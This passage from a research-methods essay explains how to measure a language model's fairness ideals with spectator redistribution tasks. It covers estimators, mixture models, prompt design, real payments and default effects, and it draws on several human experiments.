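The last row gives an impossible result. Every Merit draw is an equal split, so *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, and every Luck draw gives the winner everything, so *C* = *D* = 1. The meritocratic share is then 0 − 1 = −100 percent, while the egalitarian and libertarian shares are each 100 percent. The four shares still add up to 100 percent, so checking the total would not catch the problem.

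This happens because the estimates assume that nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from merit. That combination could still make sense if a model's choices followed the principles that a lottery's result should stand and that a split of 6 dollars to nothing is too harsh a penalty for being slower.

The row above it may be more dangerous because its result looks normal. A model that leaves everything with the lottery winner but takes 2 dollars from the better performer is scored as 100 percent libertarian, although it redistributes earnings in one of the two cases.

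The usual standard error also fails when all 200 answers agree, because the formula gives exactly zero even though the model might sometimes answer differently. The rule of three is a better guide. If something never happens in *n* independent draws, its true probability is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. With 200 draws, the probability of a different answer could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

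### Putting every case to the same system

The estimator is an indirect method for studies in which each person answers once. A researcher can give the same language model every treatment and look at the pattern of its answers.

Preuss and colleagues define the ideals for a single decider who faces several cases, so their definitions suit this experiment. Their meritocrat moves more money when chance plays a larger role. The experiment could therefore add a case in which the lottery and productivity each had a 50 percent chance of deciding the outcome. A meritocratic model that moves 3 dollars in Luck and 1 in Merit should move between 1 and 3 dollars here. An answer outside that range would suggest that the model isn't applying a meritocratic rule, even if its answers in the two main treatments fit one.

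The researcher then needs a rule for what counts as the model's answer in each treatment, for example the kind of division that makes up at least 80 percent of the draws. The threshold is arbitrary and should be set in advance. In the worked example, the model meets it in Luck, where 85 percent of draws are equal splits, but not in Merit, where 68 percent favour worker A. The researcher would conclude that the model splits equally after a lottery and has no settled answer after a contest. This is less tidy than "53 percent meritocratic", but it describes the draws more accurately.

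Direct classification also keeps different patterns from being grouped together as "other". Among the MBA students whom Preuss and colleagues could not classify, about 40 percent were weak meritocrats. The largest group among the rest moved the same intermediate amount in both cases, so the cause of the gap made no difference to them. These two patterns are the second and third rows of the table above. For a single model, the researcher can report which of the two it shows.

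A person's single choice is a noisy measure of their fairness ideal, but several choices are informative only if the earlier ones don't influence the later ones. Preuss and colleagues estimated that 22.6 percent of students were meritocrats when they used only each student's first choice, and 28.7 percent when they classified each student directly from several choices. The two methods' estimates of the type shares don't differ reliably. Running a model in separate conversations avoids the trade-off between one choice and several, because the model can answer each case hundreds of times without seeing its earlier answers.

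### Separate conversations or one long one

A researcher could also present all the cases in one conversation, as a survey does. The earlier cases and answers are then part of the model's input and can affect its next answer. After choosing (3,3) in Luck, the model might repeat it in Merit to be consistent. It might instead change its answer because only the cause differs between the two cases, which suggests that the cause is supposed to matter.

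Hosseini and colleagues measured how much the prompt format can affect a model's answers. In their main experiment, each model answered 18 versions of the kidney case in one conversation, and models chose random allocation 83 percent of the time. With a separate prompt for every question, the figure fell to 64 percent. Random allocation was still the most common answer, so their main conclusion held, but a gap of 19 percentage points is larger than many treatment effects. The comparison doesn't isolate the influence of earlier cases, because the separate prompts also left out the questions about blame and fairness that accompanied each case in the long conversation.

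Comparisons with the American and Norwegian spectators, who each saw one case, should use a separate conversation for each case. For comparisons with the MBA students, who saw three, a single conversation with the cases in random order is the better match. Running both versions takes little compute and can reveal whether a model looks meritocratic only when it sees both cases together. Such a model can distinguish luck from performance but doesn't apply the distinction unprompted.

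### Choices that pay nobody

One objection to comparing models with people is that the spectators in the original experiment determined what two people earned, whereas a model's answer usually changes nothing. The comparison is not valid if hypothetical answers don't reflect what the model would choose with real money at stake.

The evidence from people is fairly reassuring. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) surveyed 1,602 American adults, who used a slider to divide monthly earnings between two people described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and current earnings. About half of the respondents learned that one of the people they would see was real, and that one randomly selected respondent's choice would set that person's pay for a month, between $500 and $5,700. The other half made purely hypothetical choices.

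The two groups chose almost identically. Across the five pairs that everyone judged, the average share of the money given to the first person differed by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The distributions of choices also looked alike, which rules out large effects that cancel each other. Respondents couldn't be careful only in the real case, because they couldn't tell which one it was. When offered 5 dollars for a correct guess, about 5 percent identified the real person, no better than chance. When some respondents judged a few of the pairs again about a week later, their new answers correlated with their earlier ones at 0.56 on average, and slightly more in the group with real stakes. Real money may therefore make answers a little less noisy without shifting them.

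Each of the roughly 800 people in the real-stakes group had about a 1 in 800 chance of setting someone's pay. The choice could move 5,200 dollars, so the expected stake was about 6.50 dollars, close to the 6 dollars in the original spectator task. The result is therefore relevant to that task, but it doesn't show how people would choose if they were certain to set someone's monthly pay.

This result carries over to language models only in part. Hufe and Weishaar thought hypothetical answers might differ mainly because people might divide more equally to please the researcher or look good, or might pay less attention. Their study suggests that neither effect matters much for people in this kind of task. It can't show the same for a model, whose training may have rewarded agreeable answers and whose attention doesn't depend on money in any familiar way. The pairs in their study also differed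 in hours and education, among other things, and none involved a lottery, so applying the result to the Luck treatment is an extrapolation even for people.

A researcher can meet the objection directly by paying workers according to the model's choices. One way would be:

1. Recruit 120 workers on an online platform, pay each 2 dollars for a short job and form 60 pairs, 20 for each treatment. Tell the workers, before they agree to take part, that a computer program may decide how the earnings are divided.
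2. Determine the initial earnings in each pair by lottery or productivity.
3. Take ten draws for each pair, which gives 200 per treatment. The prompt describes the pair and explains that one of ten decisions, chosen at random, will set what the two workers receive.
4. Select the decision at random and pay the workers.

This would cost at most 600 dollars before the platform's charges: 240 in participation fees and up to 360 in earnings. Choosing one decision at random is standard practice. Preuss and colleagues did this with each MBA student's three choices.

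To find out whether stakes matter, the researcher would run another 200 draws per treatment with the hypothetical prompt and compare the two sets, much as Hufe and Weishaar did with people. The payment happens after the model has answered, so it can't affect the answer. Only the sentence about payment can, and it would have the same effect if it were false. A difference between the sets would therefore show only that the model divides money differently when a prompt describes the stakes as real.

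Real payments are still worth making. They keep the prompt truthful and make the model's answer an actual allocation of money, as the human spectators' answers were. They also protect later studies, because if researchers routinely promised payments they didn't make, future models could learn from the published papers that such promises are false.

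## Telling apart rules that lead to the same split

In the 6-dollar task, even a complete set of answers, such as (3,3) after a lottery and (6,0) after a performance contest, fits several rules that would give different splits in other cases.

### Different reasons for the same answer

Egalitarians and meritocrats split the money equally after a lottery, and so does a utilitarian who thinks an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more. If the value of an income is its logarithm, a common assumption, the utilitarian maximises ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the workers' incomes. This is the same as maximising *a* × *b*. With 6 dollars to share, the utilitarian therefore gives each worker 3, in Merit as well as in Luck.

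The Efficiency treatment can separate the utilitarian from the egalitarian only on some menus. On the menu that Americans and Norwegians saw, (4,1) and (2,2) both have a product of 4, so the utilitarian could pick either. On the shorter American menu from the 60-country study, (3.6,1.2) has a product of 4.32, so the utilitarian prefers it to (2,2), while an egalitarian who doesn't mind waste picks (2,2). A simpler test, which involves no waste, is to add to the prompt that worker A is rich and worker B is poor. The utilitarian then gives B more than half, while an egalitarian who cares only about pay for this job still splits the money equally.

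An answer of (6,0) after a contest is just as ambiguous. The spectator may think that the better worker deserves the money, that a payment rule should stand once it is in place, or that rewarding output makes people work harder.

Comparing Merit with Luck helps separate following the payment rule from rewarding desert. Someone who lets any rule stand or accepts the status quo would also leave the money with a lottery winner, and the usual estimators count both as libertarian. A direct conflict between rule and desert is more informative. If the lottery picked worker A although worker B had produced more, someone who rewards desert would favour B, while someone who follows the rule would favour A.

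A researcher can test whether a spectator is trying to encourage effort by varying what happens after the division. In one version, both workers are about to do a second round and will learn how the spectator divided the money. In the other, they have no more work to do and will never learn the reason for their pay. A spectator who cares only about desert should choose the same division in both versions, while one who wants to encourage effort has a reason to reward output more in the first.

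### Contributions and rates

In a richer task, the three ideals can imply different splits within a single case. Suppose two people each choose how much to contribute, and chance sets the rate at which each contribution grows. A contributes 40 at rate 2 and B contributes 60 at rate 1. A produces 80 and B produces 60, so there is a total of 140 to divide.

| Ideal | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
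| Egalitarian | Half each | 70 | 70 |
| Meritocratic | In proportion to contributions, 40 to 60 | 56 | 84 |
| Libertarian | Each keeps what he or she produced | 80 | 60 |

Changing the numbers also affects each ideal's split differently. If chance had given B a rate of 2 as well, A's libertarian share would fall from 57 to 40 percent, while the meritocratic share would stay at 40 percent and the egalitarian share at 50. Changing B's contribution would alter both the meritocratic and the libertarian share.

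*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, by Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, used this design with people who had their own money at stake. Each of the 96 students received 300 Norwegian kroner, about 50 dollars, and a randomly assigned rate of 2 or 4. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two pairings with other students, and they kept whatever they didn't invest. In each pairing, both students saw the two rates and the two investments, then proposed how to divide the joint proceeds. A randomly chosen proposal determined what they were paid.

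The pairings produced 190 usable decisions of four kinds:

| Rates | Investments | Ideals that agree | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | All three | 44 |
| Same | Different | Meritocratic and libertarian | 50 |
| Different | Same | Egalitarian and meritocratic | 54 |
| Different | Different | Usually none | 42 |

Pairs with different rates and the same investment resemble the Luck treatment, and pairs with the same rate and different investments resemble Merit. Only pairs that differ in both rate and investment can separate all three ideals in one decision, and some of those pairs fail to. For example, 100 kroner at rate 4 and 200 kroner at rate 2 both produce 400, so the egalitarian and the libertarian both choose an equal split, while the meritocrat gives about 267 kroner to the first student and 533 to the second. Anyone writing such cases for a language model should check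 that the three ideals imply clearly different amounts.

The average amount that people offer each other doesn't show which fairness ideal they apply. Under any of the ideals, two partners' fair shares add up to the whole, so the average fair offer is always half. If a researcher shows a language model each case twice, with A and B swapped, and averages A's share, the result will be 50 percent whether the model is consistently egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian. The researcher can tell these ideals apart by looking at how the split changes with contributions and rates.

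The experiment's weak point is that it treats a larger investment as merit. Eighty-five of the 96 students invested all 300 kroner, putting 200 into one pairing and 100 into the other. So when a student who had invested 200 was paired with one who had invested 100, both had usually invested the same total. The larger investment was a choice, but it hardly showed greater effort or sacrifice. The students couldn't know this, because they saw only what their partner had invested in that pairing.

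In a 2005 working paper on the same experiment, Cappelen and colleagues called the two factors talent and effort instead of rate of return and investment. The difference matters because many people who think a random rate of return is undeserved don't think the same about talent. Andre (2023) notes in *Shallow Meritocracy* that people commonly treat talents and skills as important parts of merit, although circumstances shape those too.

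The standard Merit treatment can't show which of the two a spectator rewards, because productivity is the product of both. The same arithmetic can separate them. Suppose A works for 40 minutes and completes 2 items a minute, B works for 60 minutes and completes 1 item a minute, and each item earns 1 dollar. The total is again 140 dollars. Giving A 56 dollars and B 84 rewards time spent, while giving A 80 dollars and B 60 rewards output.

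The researcher then tells the story in two versions. In the first, A is faster because of natural ability. In the second, both are equally able, but a lottery gave A better software. A language model that splits the money 80 to 60 in the first version and 56 to 84 in the second treats talent as merit and equipment as luck. A researcher who used only the first version might label the same model libertarian.

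### Fitting ideals to repeated choices

Real answers rarely match an ideal in every case. To allow for this, economists assume that each possible division has a score, which depends on how fair it is, plus some random noise, and that the decider picks the division with the highest sum. This is a random-utility model. With one standard assumption about the noise, it gives a simple formula, the logit rule, for the probability that a spectator with ideal *k* chooses division *y*:

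*P*ₖ(*y*) = exp(−*b*(*y* − *m*ₖ)²) / Σₛ exp(−*b*(*s* − *m*ₖ)²)

Here *m*ₖ is worker A's fair amount under ideal *k*, and the sum runs over every amount *s* on the menu. The number *b* measures how strongly the spectator avoids unfair divisions. At *b* = 0 all divisions are equally likely, and when *b* is large, the spectator almost always picks the one nearest to the ideal.

Nobody observes which ideal a person holds, so the researcher treats the group as a mixture. If a share λₖ of people hold ideal *k*, the probability of one person's answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ is

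*L* = Σₖ λₖ × *P*ₖ(*y*₁) × *P*ₖ(*y*₂).

The two probabilities are multiplied inside the sum because each person is assumed to apply the same ideal both times. A computer then searches for the shares and the value of *b* that make everyone's answers most probable.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues estimated the shares of the three types among the students using a version with an extra term for the decider's own income and a weight on fairness that varied between students. They also checked whether they needed all three ideals by comparing log-likelihoods, which are closer to zero when a model fits better. The log-likelihood was −337.6 with all three ideals, −368.0 without egalitarians, −367.0 without meritocrats and −350.7 without libertarians. Even the smallest drop, from leaving out libertarians, makes the observed choices about half a million times less probable.

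The shares are much less certain, with standard errors of 9.0 percentage points for egalitarians, 8.8 for meritocrats and 6.6 for libertarians. The libertarian share of 18.4 percent, for example, could plausibly be between 5 and 31 percent. The errors are this large because the study infers ideals from two decisions by each of 96 people, most of whom also wanted the money for themselves.

A language model acting as a spectator has no income term, which makes the calculation short. Take the case with 140 to divide, and let the menu offer A 56, 70 or 80. With *b* = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the logit rule gives these probabilities:

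| Ideal | A gets 56 | A gets 70 | A gets 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.093 | 0.663 | 0.244 |
| Meritocratic | 0.874 | 0.123 | 0.003 |
| Libertarian | 0.002 | 0.268 | 0.729 |

Suppose that three draws give A 56, 56 and 70. If the model applies one ideal throughout, the probability of these answers is:

- **Egalitarian:** 0.093 × 0.093 × 0.663 ≈ 0.006
- **Meritocratic:** 0.874 × 0.874 × 0.123 ≈ 0.094
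- **Libertarian:** 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.268 ≈ 0.000001

With a weight of one third on each ideal, the likelihood of the mixture is (0.006 + 0.094 + 0.000001)/3 ≈ 0.033. The meritocratic ideal contributes about 94 percent of that (0.094/0.100). For a group of people, the weights are the shares of the population that hold each ideal. Here they express the researcher's uncertainty about one system, so the 94 percent is the probability that the model follows a meritocratic rule, assuming it follows one of these three, and not a measure of how meritocratic the model is.

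The calculation assumes that the model never switches ideals between draws. Suppose that 30 draws give 20 answers of 56, the meritocratic split, and 10 of 70, the egalitarian one. The log-likelihood is −20.5 if the model always applies the meritocratic ideal but with more noise (*b* ≈ 0.0055), and −19.1 if it applies the meritocratic ideal in two thirds of draws and the egalitarian one in the rest, almost without noise. The difference is too small to choose between these two explanations with any confidence.

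Adding options to the menu would help more than sampling repeatedly from the same three. If the menu also offered 50 and 63, a model that applies the meritocratic ideal with some noise would sometimes pick those, while a model that switches between two ideals would pick only 56 or 70.

### Choices that fit none of the three ideals

A mixture model with three ideals has no class for people who hold a fourth view. It treats their answers as noisy versions of one of the three, so the estimated shares can look clean even when the ideals describe the group badly. This problem can be large, since 44.3 percent of the MBA students at Cornell University fell outside the three types.

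Preuss and colleagues ran that experiment during mandatory classes in 2023 and 2024. Workers recruited online spent five minutes turning three-letter words into number codes, and the winner of each pair received 6 dollars. Each student then divided the earnings of three pairs, one for each treatment, in steps of 50 cents. The students knew who had won but not how many words each worker had encoded. Their divisions had an average inequality of 0.43 after a coin flip and 0.61 after a contest, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 across four American samples.

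The repeated choices show what many of the unclassified students were doing. Of all students, 11.1 percent moved 1 or 2 dollars to the loser after a coin flip and nothing after a contest. Another 8.4 percent moved 2 dollars after a coin flip and 1 after a contest. The researchers call these two groups, 19.5 percent of the students in total, weak meritocrats or moderates. Their average implemented inequality was 0.62, against 0.37 for the meritocrats.

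One could describe such a person as compromising between two ideals. Suppose a student puts a weight of one third on the initial earnings and two thirds on a meritocratic division. After a coin flip, the meritocratic division gives the loser 3 dollars, so the compromise gives 2. If the student thinks the loser of a contest should get 1.50, the compromise gives 1 dollar. This reproduces the second pattern exactly. A researcher could add this type to the mixture, estimate the weight along with the other parameters, and see whether the fit improves.

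Part of what looks like a weaker ideal may be a different view of how people come to be rich or poor. The second cohort of students explained in their own words what mainly drives income inequality in the United States. A quarter of the meritocrats mentioned historical or systemic forces, compared with only 3.8 percent of the moderates. In an exploratory calculation, such differences accounted for about 20 percent of the gap in redistribution between the two groups.

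The students' pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because Preuss and colleagues found a similar share of unclassified people among Cornell business undergraduates. If a language model often answers (4,2) after a lottery, the analysis should include a separate type for that answer, because a mixture of only three ideals would hide it.

### Effort that circumstances shape

The contributions-and-rates design treats a contribution as a free choice and a rate as luck. In real life the two are linked, because people with poor prospects have less reason to try. A meritocrat then has to decide whether low effort still counts as low merit when bad luck discouraged it.

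Andre tested this with workers who collected email addresses for a piece rate. A lottery gave one worker in each pair 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. In one condition, the workers learned their rate only after they had finished, so both had the same expectations when they decided how much to do. In the other, they learned it before they started, and workers completed an average of 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5.0 at the low rate.

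Then 653 Americans, acting as spectators, divided the earnings of such pairs. Each spectator judged the same seven hypothetical cases and one real case, without knowing which was real. If spectators thought a discouraged worker deserved some compensation, they would give the low-rate worker more when both workers had known their rates in advance. They gave the low-rate worker 43.6 percent of the money when the workers had known their rates in advance and 44.1 percent when they had not. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points.

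The spectators did correct for the rate itself, since the low-rate worker would have received only 31.9 percent without redistribution, but they didn't correct for the rate's effect on the worker's effort. Ignorance of that effect doesn't explain this, because spectators thought on average that workers did 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate as at the low one, close to the true figure of 3.33. Reminding them of the effect just before they decided also made no difference.

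Certainty about the particular worker did matter. In a further experiment with 945 people, Andre had workers commit in advance to a number of tasks at each rate. Some spectators learned that, at the high rate, the low-rate worker would have done as much as the other worker. Others learned that he would have done no more than he did. The first group gave him 9.7 percentage points more than the second. Spectators who didn't know what he would have done at the high rate treated him much like a worker who would not have done more.

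The average combines people who disagree. Using a mixture model with four types, Andre estimated that 40 percent of Americans reward the effort people actually make and 28 percent reward the effort they would have made in comparable circumstances. Another 16 percent are libertarian and 15 percent egalitarian. Both of the larger groups are meritocratic, and neither position is obviously confused. People who reward actual effort can argue that a worker who did less also bore less of the burden of working, and that incentives suffer if people aren't accountable for what they do.

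A researcher can put the same question to a language model, but needs to choose the numbers carefully because different rules can produce the same split. Suppose A completes 35 tasks at 50 cents each and B completes 15 at 10 cents each, for a total of 19 dollars. Rewarding actual effort gives B 30 percent, or 5.70 dollars. If B would have completed 35 tasks at A's rate, rewarding comparable effort gives B half, the same as an egalitarian split. If B would have completed 25 tasks instead, rewarding comparable effort gives B 25/60 of the money, or about 7.92 dollars, which differs from the egalitarian split. Andre estimated the four types from randomly generated cases, which largely avoid such ties.

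### Uncertainty about who performed better

In the Merit treatment, spectators know that the winner did better. Outside the laboratory, people mostly see who earned more and have to guess why. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, give a formula for what a meritocrat should do in that situation. Let *f* be the fair share for the worse performer and π the probability that the winner was the better performer. A spectator who wants to be as close as possible to the fair division, on average, gives the loser the share

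*r* = π*f* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*).

If the worse performer deserves a tenth (*f* = 0.1), the loser should get 10 percent when π, the probability that the winner performed better, is 1, 30 percent when π is 0.75 and 50 percent when π is 0.5. At π = 0.5 the split is equal whatever *f* is. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues show in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behavior* that a meritocrat who is unsure whether performance or luck decided the outcome can therefore behave much like an egalitarian.

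This also complicates the Luck treatment. The lottery result gives no information about performance, so a meritocrat may split the money equally because they don't know which worker did better. They would give more to worker B if they learned that B had produced more, even though a lottery had determined the earnings. Another meritocrat might think that performance is irrelevant to lottery money and would still split it equally. The standard task provides no way to distinguish between these two meritocrats.

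Spectators' guesses about π can be badly wrong, especially when luck gives workers unequal opportunities. Preuss and colleagues had 1,170 Americans each divide a 5-dollar prize between the two workers in each of 12 pairs. For a third of the spectators, the more productive worker won unless a coin flip decided the winner, and they saw the probability of a coin flip. For the rest, each worker's output was scaled by a random multiplier between 1 and 4, and the higher score won. In the main comparison, spectators moved 27.6 percent of the money to the loser when luck came from coin flips and 23.4 percent when it came from multipliers.

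The difference could be a matter of principle, since some people may find unequal opportunities less objectionable than a coin flip. But spectators also misjudged the effect of the multipliers. They responded to the difference between the two numbers, so they treated a multiplier of 2 against 1 like a multiplier of 3 against 2. The worse performer's chance of winning depends on the ratio, though, and is 46 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second. When the researchers stated the probability that the winner had done better, the gap between the two kinds of luck shrank and remained statistically clear at only two of the 12 levels of probability. Most of the apparent difference in principle therefore came from spectators misjudging the odds.

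A false belief can make someone look like a different fairness type. In *Fairness and limited information*, Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022) had 425 first-year students at a Norwegian business school divide earnings that were the sum of a worker's performance and a random number. About half the students saw both parts. The others saw only the sum and had to estimate performance from it, knowing how performance and luck were distributed among the workers.

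The best estimate lies between the worker's earnings and the average performance of all workers:

estimated performance = (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × earnings

In this experiment, ρ should be about 0.56. Suppose that the average performance is 60 and that two workers earned 80 and 40 points. Three meritocrats who all want to pay in proportion to performance would divide the 120 points as follows:

| How the spectator treats earnings | ρ | Division | Looks |
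|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 60 to 60 | Egalitarian |
| Weighs them correctly | 0.56 | 71 to 49 | Meritocratic |
| Takes them as performance | 1 | 80 to 40 | Libertarian |

The students' choices fit this pattern. Hiding the two parts barely changed the average inequality of their splits, but it raised the share of equal splits by 5.9 percentage points and the share of decisions that left earnings unchanged by 10.2 points.

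The estimated share of each fairness type depended heavily on what the statistical model assumed about students' beliefs about performance. Among students who saw everything, 81 percent were meritocrats. When the researchers analysed both groups together and assumed that everyone estimated performance correctly, that share fell to 65 percent, with 11 percent egalitarians and 24 percent libertarians. When they allowed for mistakes, the share of meritocrats returned to 81 percent and the model fit the data better. The mistakes estimated in this second analysis also resembled those in the students' own paid guesses about performance, which supports the explanation beyond the improved fit. In the published version, Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2024) estimate that differences in how people form these beliefs cause twice as much polarisation as differences in fairness views.

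### Separating a belief from an ideal in a language model

The same confusion can arise with a language model, particularly when the prompt doesn't explain the gap in earnings. A model given "worker A earned 6 dollars and worker B earned nothing" might split the money equally because it applies a rule of equal division whatever caused the gap, or because it treats the gap as luck. A researcher can test which by keeping the earnings fixed and varying the information the prompt gives about performance.

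Suppose that a coin flip had a 50 percent chance of deciding the winner, that productivity decided otherwise, and that worker A won. A coin flip picks the worse worker half the time, so the probability that A was better is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Four versions of the prompt would end differently:

1. The prompt stops there.
2. It adds that there is a 75 percent chance that A was more productive.
3. It adds that A was in fact more productive.
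4. It adds that B was in fact more productive, and that A won on the coin flip.

For a meritocrat who thinks that (5,1) is fair when A was better, the formula above gives the following predictions:

| Ideal and belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Meritocratic, correct belief | (4,2) | (4,2) | (5,1) | (1,5) |
| Meritocratic, thinks that winning reveals nothing | (3,3) | (4,2) | (5,1) | (1,5) |
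| Meritocratic, thinks that the winner must be better | (5,1) | (4,2) | (5,1) | (1,5) |
| Libertarian | (6,0) | (6,0) | (6,0) | (6,0) |

In the first version, an egalitarian and a meritocrat who learns nothing from the result give the same answer. The other three versions separate them. The fourth is especially useful because it sets performance against the outcome. It also separates a libertarian from a meritocrat who thinks a better performer should get everything, who both answer (6,0) in the third version. A meritocrat who thinks the result of a coin flip should be shared equally, whoever performed better, would answer (3,3) in the fourth version but not in the third, and would need a separate row.

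The researcher should also ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely it is that A was more productive. If it answers 75 percent but splits the money equally in the first version, a mistake about the probability is not a good explanation for the equal split. As in Andre's experiment, the model may estimate the odds correctly but not use them when dividing the money. An equal split that persists in the third version points to an egalitarian rule, at least for this case.

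Stating a probability can correct a belief, but it may also suggest that performance ought to matter. Preuss and colleagues found that the information made spectators more responsive to the chance that the better worker had lost, even when luck came from a coin flip and the probability was easy to work out. In that group, a rise of 10 percentage points in this chance increased redistribution by 3.7 points without the information and by 5.2 with it. A control prompt can help to separate the two effects by stating that there is a 50 percent chance that a coin flip decided and, if so, a 50 percent chance that it picked the less productive worker. This draws attention to performance but leaves the model to work out that the more productive worker had a 75 percent chance of winning. If the control changes the split as much as the stated probability does, the stated probability probably affected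 the model more by suggesting that performance matters than by correcting a belief.

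## Defaults, non-intervention and refusal to choose

Some spectators counted as libertarian may have left (6,0) unchanged for reasons other than fairness, such as treating it as a recommendation or wanting to avoid the decision. To test this, researchers have varied the default, which is the division that takes effect if the spectator changes nothing.

### The same lottery with an equal default

Valasek, Vorjohann and Wang (2024), in *Fairness Preferences and Default Effects*, changed the default and kept the choices the same. Valasek (2024), in *Default effects in fairness preference elicitation*, had set out the design before the analysis began. The plan was to have 250 spectators from the United States and 250 from Sweden in each of three versions, all choosing from (6,0), (5,1), (4,2) and (3,3):

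- **Unequal default.** A random draw gave worker A 6 dollars and worker B nothing, as in the usual Luck treatment.
- **Equal default.** After finishing the job, the workers learned that a random decision had given each of them 3 dollars. The option to keep (3,3) came first, under the words "I do not change the earnings".
- **No default.** The workers had not started yet. The spectator chose a payment plan, such as 6 dollars for one randomly selected worker and nothing for the other, and the workers would learn the plan before they began.

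Implemented inequality fell by more than 65 percent depending on the default, and the difference between the countries disappeared. A 65 percent fall would reduce the inequality that Americans implemented in the original Luck treatment from 0.36 to about 0.13, below the Norwegian figure of 0.17.

The version without a default is harder to interpret because it also changes when spectators choose. *Fair Institutions*, a companion study, found that Scandinavian spectators were more likely than American spectators to equalise earnings when they chose after the work, but found no evidence of a difference when they chose beforehand. Timing alone may therefore affect a comparison between countries.

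In the usual model, a spectator without efficiency costs gives worker B the fair share, *y* = *m*, whatever the default. The results contradict that. Valasek and colleagues propose instead that people form a reference point from two things, the division that their fairness ideal suggests and the default. A simple version is

*r* = (1 − *w*)*m* + *w*·*d*,

where *r* is the share the spectator aims to give worker B, *d* is the share that B gets by default and *w* is the weight on the default, from 0 to 1.

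Choices under a single default aren't enough to infer both *m* and *w*. Suppose a spectator chooses (4,2) when the default is (6,0), so *r* = 1/3 and *d* = 0. The spectator may consider an equal split fair and put a weight of one third on the default, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or may consider (4,2) fair and ignore the default. With a (3,3) default, the first kind of spectator would choose (3,3) and the second would still choose (4,2). The weak meritocrats among the Cornell MBA students, who left lottery winners somewhat ahead, could be ordinary meritocrats who give the default some weight.

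The experiment is weaker evidence against the libertarian label than it appears from the 65 percent figure. In the version with an equal default, the lottery itself gave each worker 3 dollars. Someone who thinks that people own whatever a lottery gives them would leave that split alone too, and would look the same as a spectator with *w* = 1. The disappearance of the country difference is ambiguous for the same reason. Libertarians, egalitarians and people who follow defaults all choose (3,3) when it is the starting point, so a country with many libertarians would look the same as one with few. The result does undermine any claim based on a single default about how much inequality a population accepts.

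### Making it easier to do nothing

A researcher can also keep the default and make it more prominent. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, recruited 206 Americans as spectators for pairs of workers who had chosen a lottery ticket over a sure 1.40 dollars. One worker in each pair had won 4 dollars and the other nothing. In the baseline, 106 spectators typed how much to move to the loser, which could be zero. The other 100 first had to tick either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who ticked the first box then typed an amount.

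The same amounts were available in both versions, but the share who moved nothing rose from 12.3 to 38.0 percent, and equal splits fell from 41.5 to 31.0 percent. An earlier run with a slightly different procedure gave a similar result, with the average transfer falling from 157 to 86 points out of 400.

Implemented inequality rose from 0.42 in the baseline to 0.56 in the other version. These figures understate the change because 12 spectators in the baseline gave everything to the loser, compared with only one in the other version, and that choice scores 1, the same as leaving everything with the winner. Almost all of these spectators gave empty or unclear reasons, so some had probably misread the question.

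A wish to save time might explain part of the effect, because ticking "I do not want to redistribute" skipped a screen. Participants who ticked it finished in 931 seconds on average, compared with 1,146 for the others. People who moved nothing were also faster in the baseline, where doing so skipped no screen, but Telle and Tjøtta don't rule out the explanation.

Some spectators may also dislike taking money from a person, whatever the default. Keinprecht (2025), in *Third party loss aversion reduces spectator redistribution*, found that spectators were 7 percentage points less likely to change a division if the change made one person lose money. This held even when equality, efficiency and concern for the worse-off person favoured the change. The design separates this effect from a general attachment to the status quo.

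### Students in China and France

If people in some countries are more reluctant to change a default, the standard task will make those countries look more tolerant of inequality. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suspected in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* that this reluctance explained why Chinese spectators in earlier experiments had redistributed little and hardly distinguished luck from merit.

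The participants were 337 students at selective Chinese universities and 233 at selective French institutions. Each student decided seven cases, including a lottery and a performance contest, and most cases involved 12 units of money. For a random half of the students, the winner started with all 12 units. For the rest, the winner started with 7 and the loser with 5. About 5 percent of students had their choices carried out with real workers.

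The default had a large effect. After a lottery, 21 percent of all students chose 12 to 0 when it was the default, but only 3 percent chose it when the default was 7 to 5. 46 percent chose 7 to 5 when it was the default, and 11 percent chose it when it wasn't. Chinese students left the default unchanged in 34 percent of decisions, while French students did so in 16 percent.

Belguise and colleagues then removed the unchanged decisions. The table shows how many of the 12 pieces the lottery's loser received on average:

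| Default | Decisions included | French | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | All | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 to 0 | Changed only | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 7 to 5 | All | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 to 5 | Changed only | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The difference between the countries disappears with the unequal default but almost doubles with the nearly equal one. It grows because French students who changed the nearly equal default mostly moved to 6 each, while Chinese students who changed it generally made the division more unequal. Removing unchanged decisions also makes the Chinese students look more meritocratic. Across both defaults, they gave the loser of a lottery 0.12 pieces more than the loser of a contest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Without the unchanged decisions, it rose to 0.39 pieces.

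The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons have a selection problem, because only people who dislike a default enough to act will change it. If acting is harder for Chinese students, those who did act may have had unusually strong objections, and their choices may not resemble what the others would have wanted. The effect of the default itself is a firmer finding because the default was randomly assigned. This effect matters for the 60-country study by Almås and colleagues, which also started every pair with one worker holding all the money.

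### Non-intervention as a fairness view

Some people who leave a default alone do so on principle. Telle and Tjøtta asked spectators what had motivated them, and two coders who didn't know about the treatments sorted the answers. Of the 38 people who ticked "I do not want to redistribute", one coder found that 31 gave procedural reasons and the other found 33, such as "I don't think it's my right to interfere." Many others pointed out that both workers had known the risk and chosen the lottery. This suggests that most were not simply avoiding effort.

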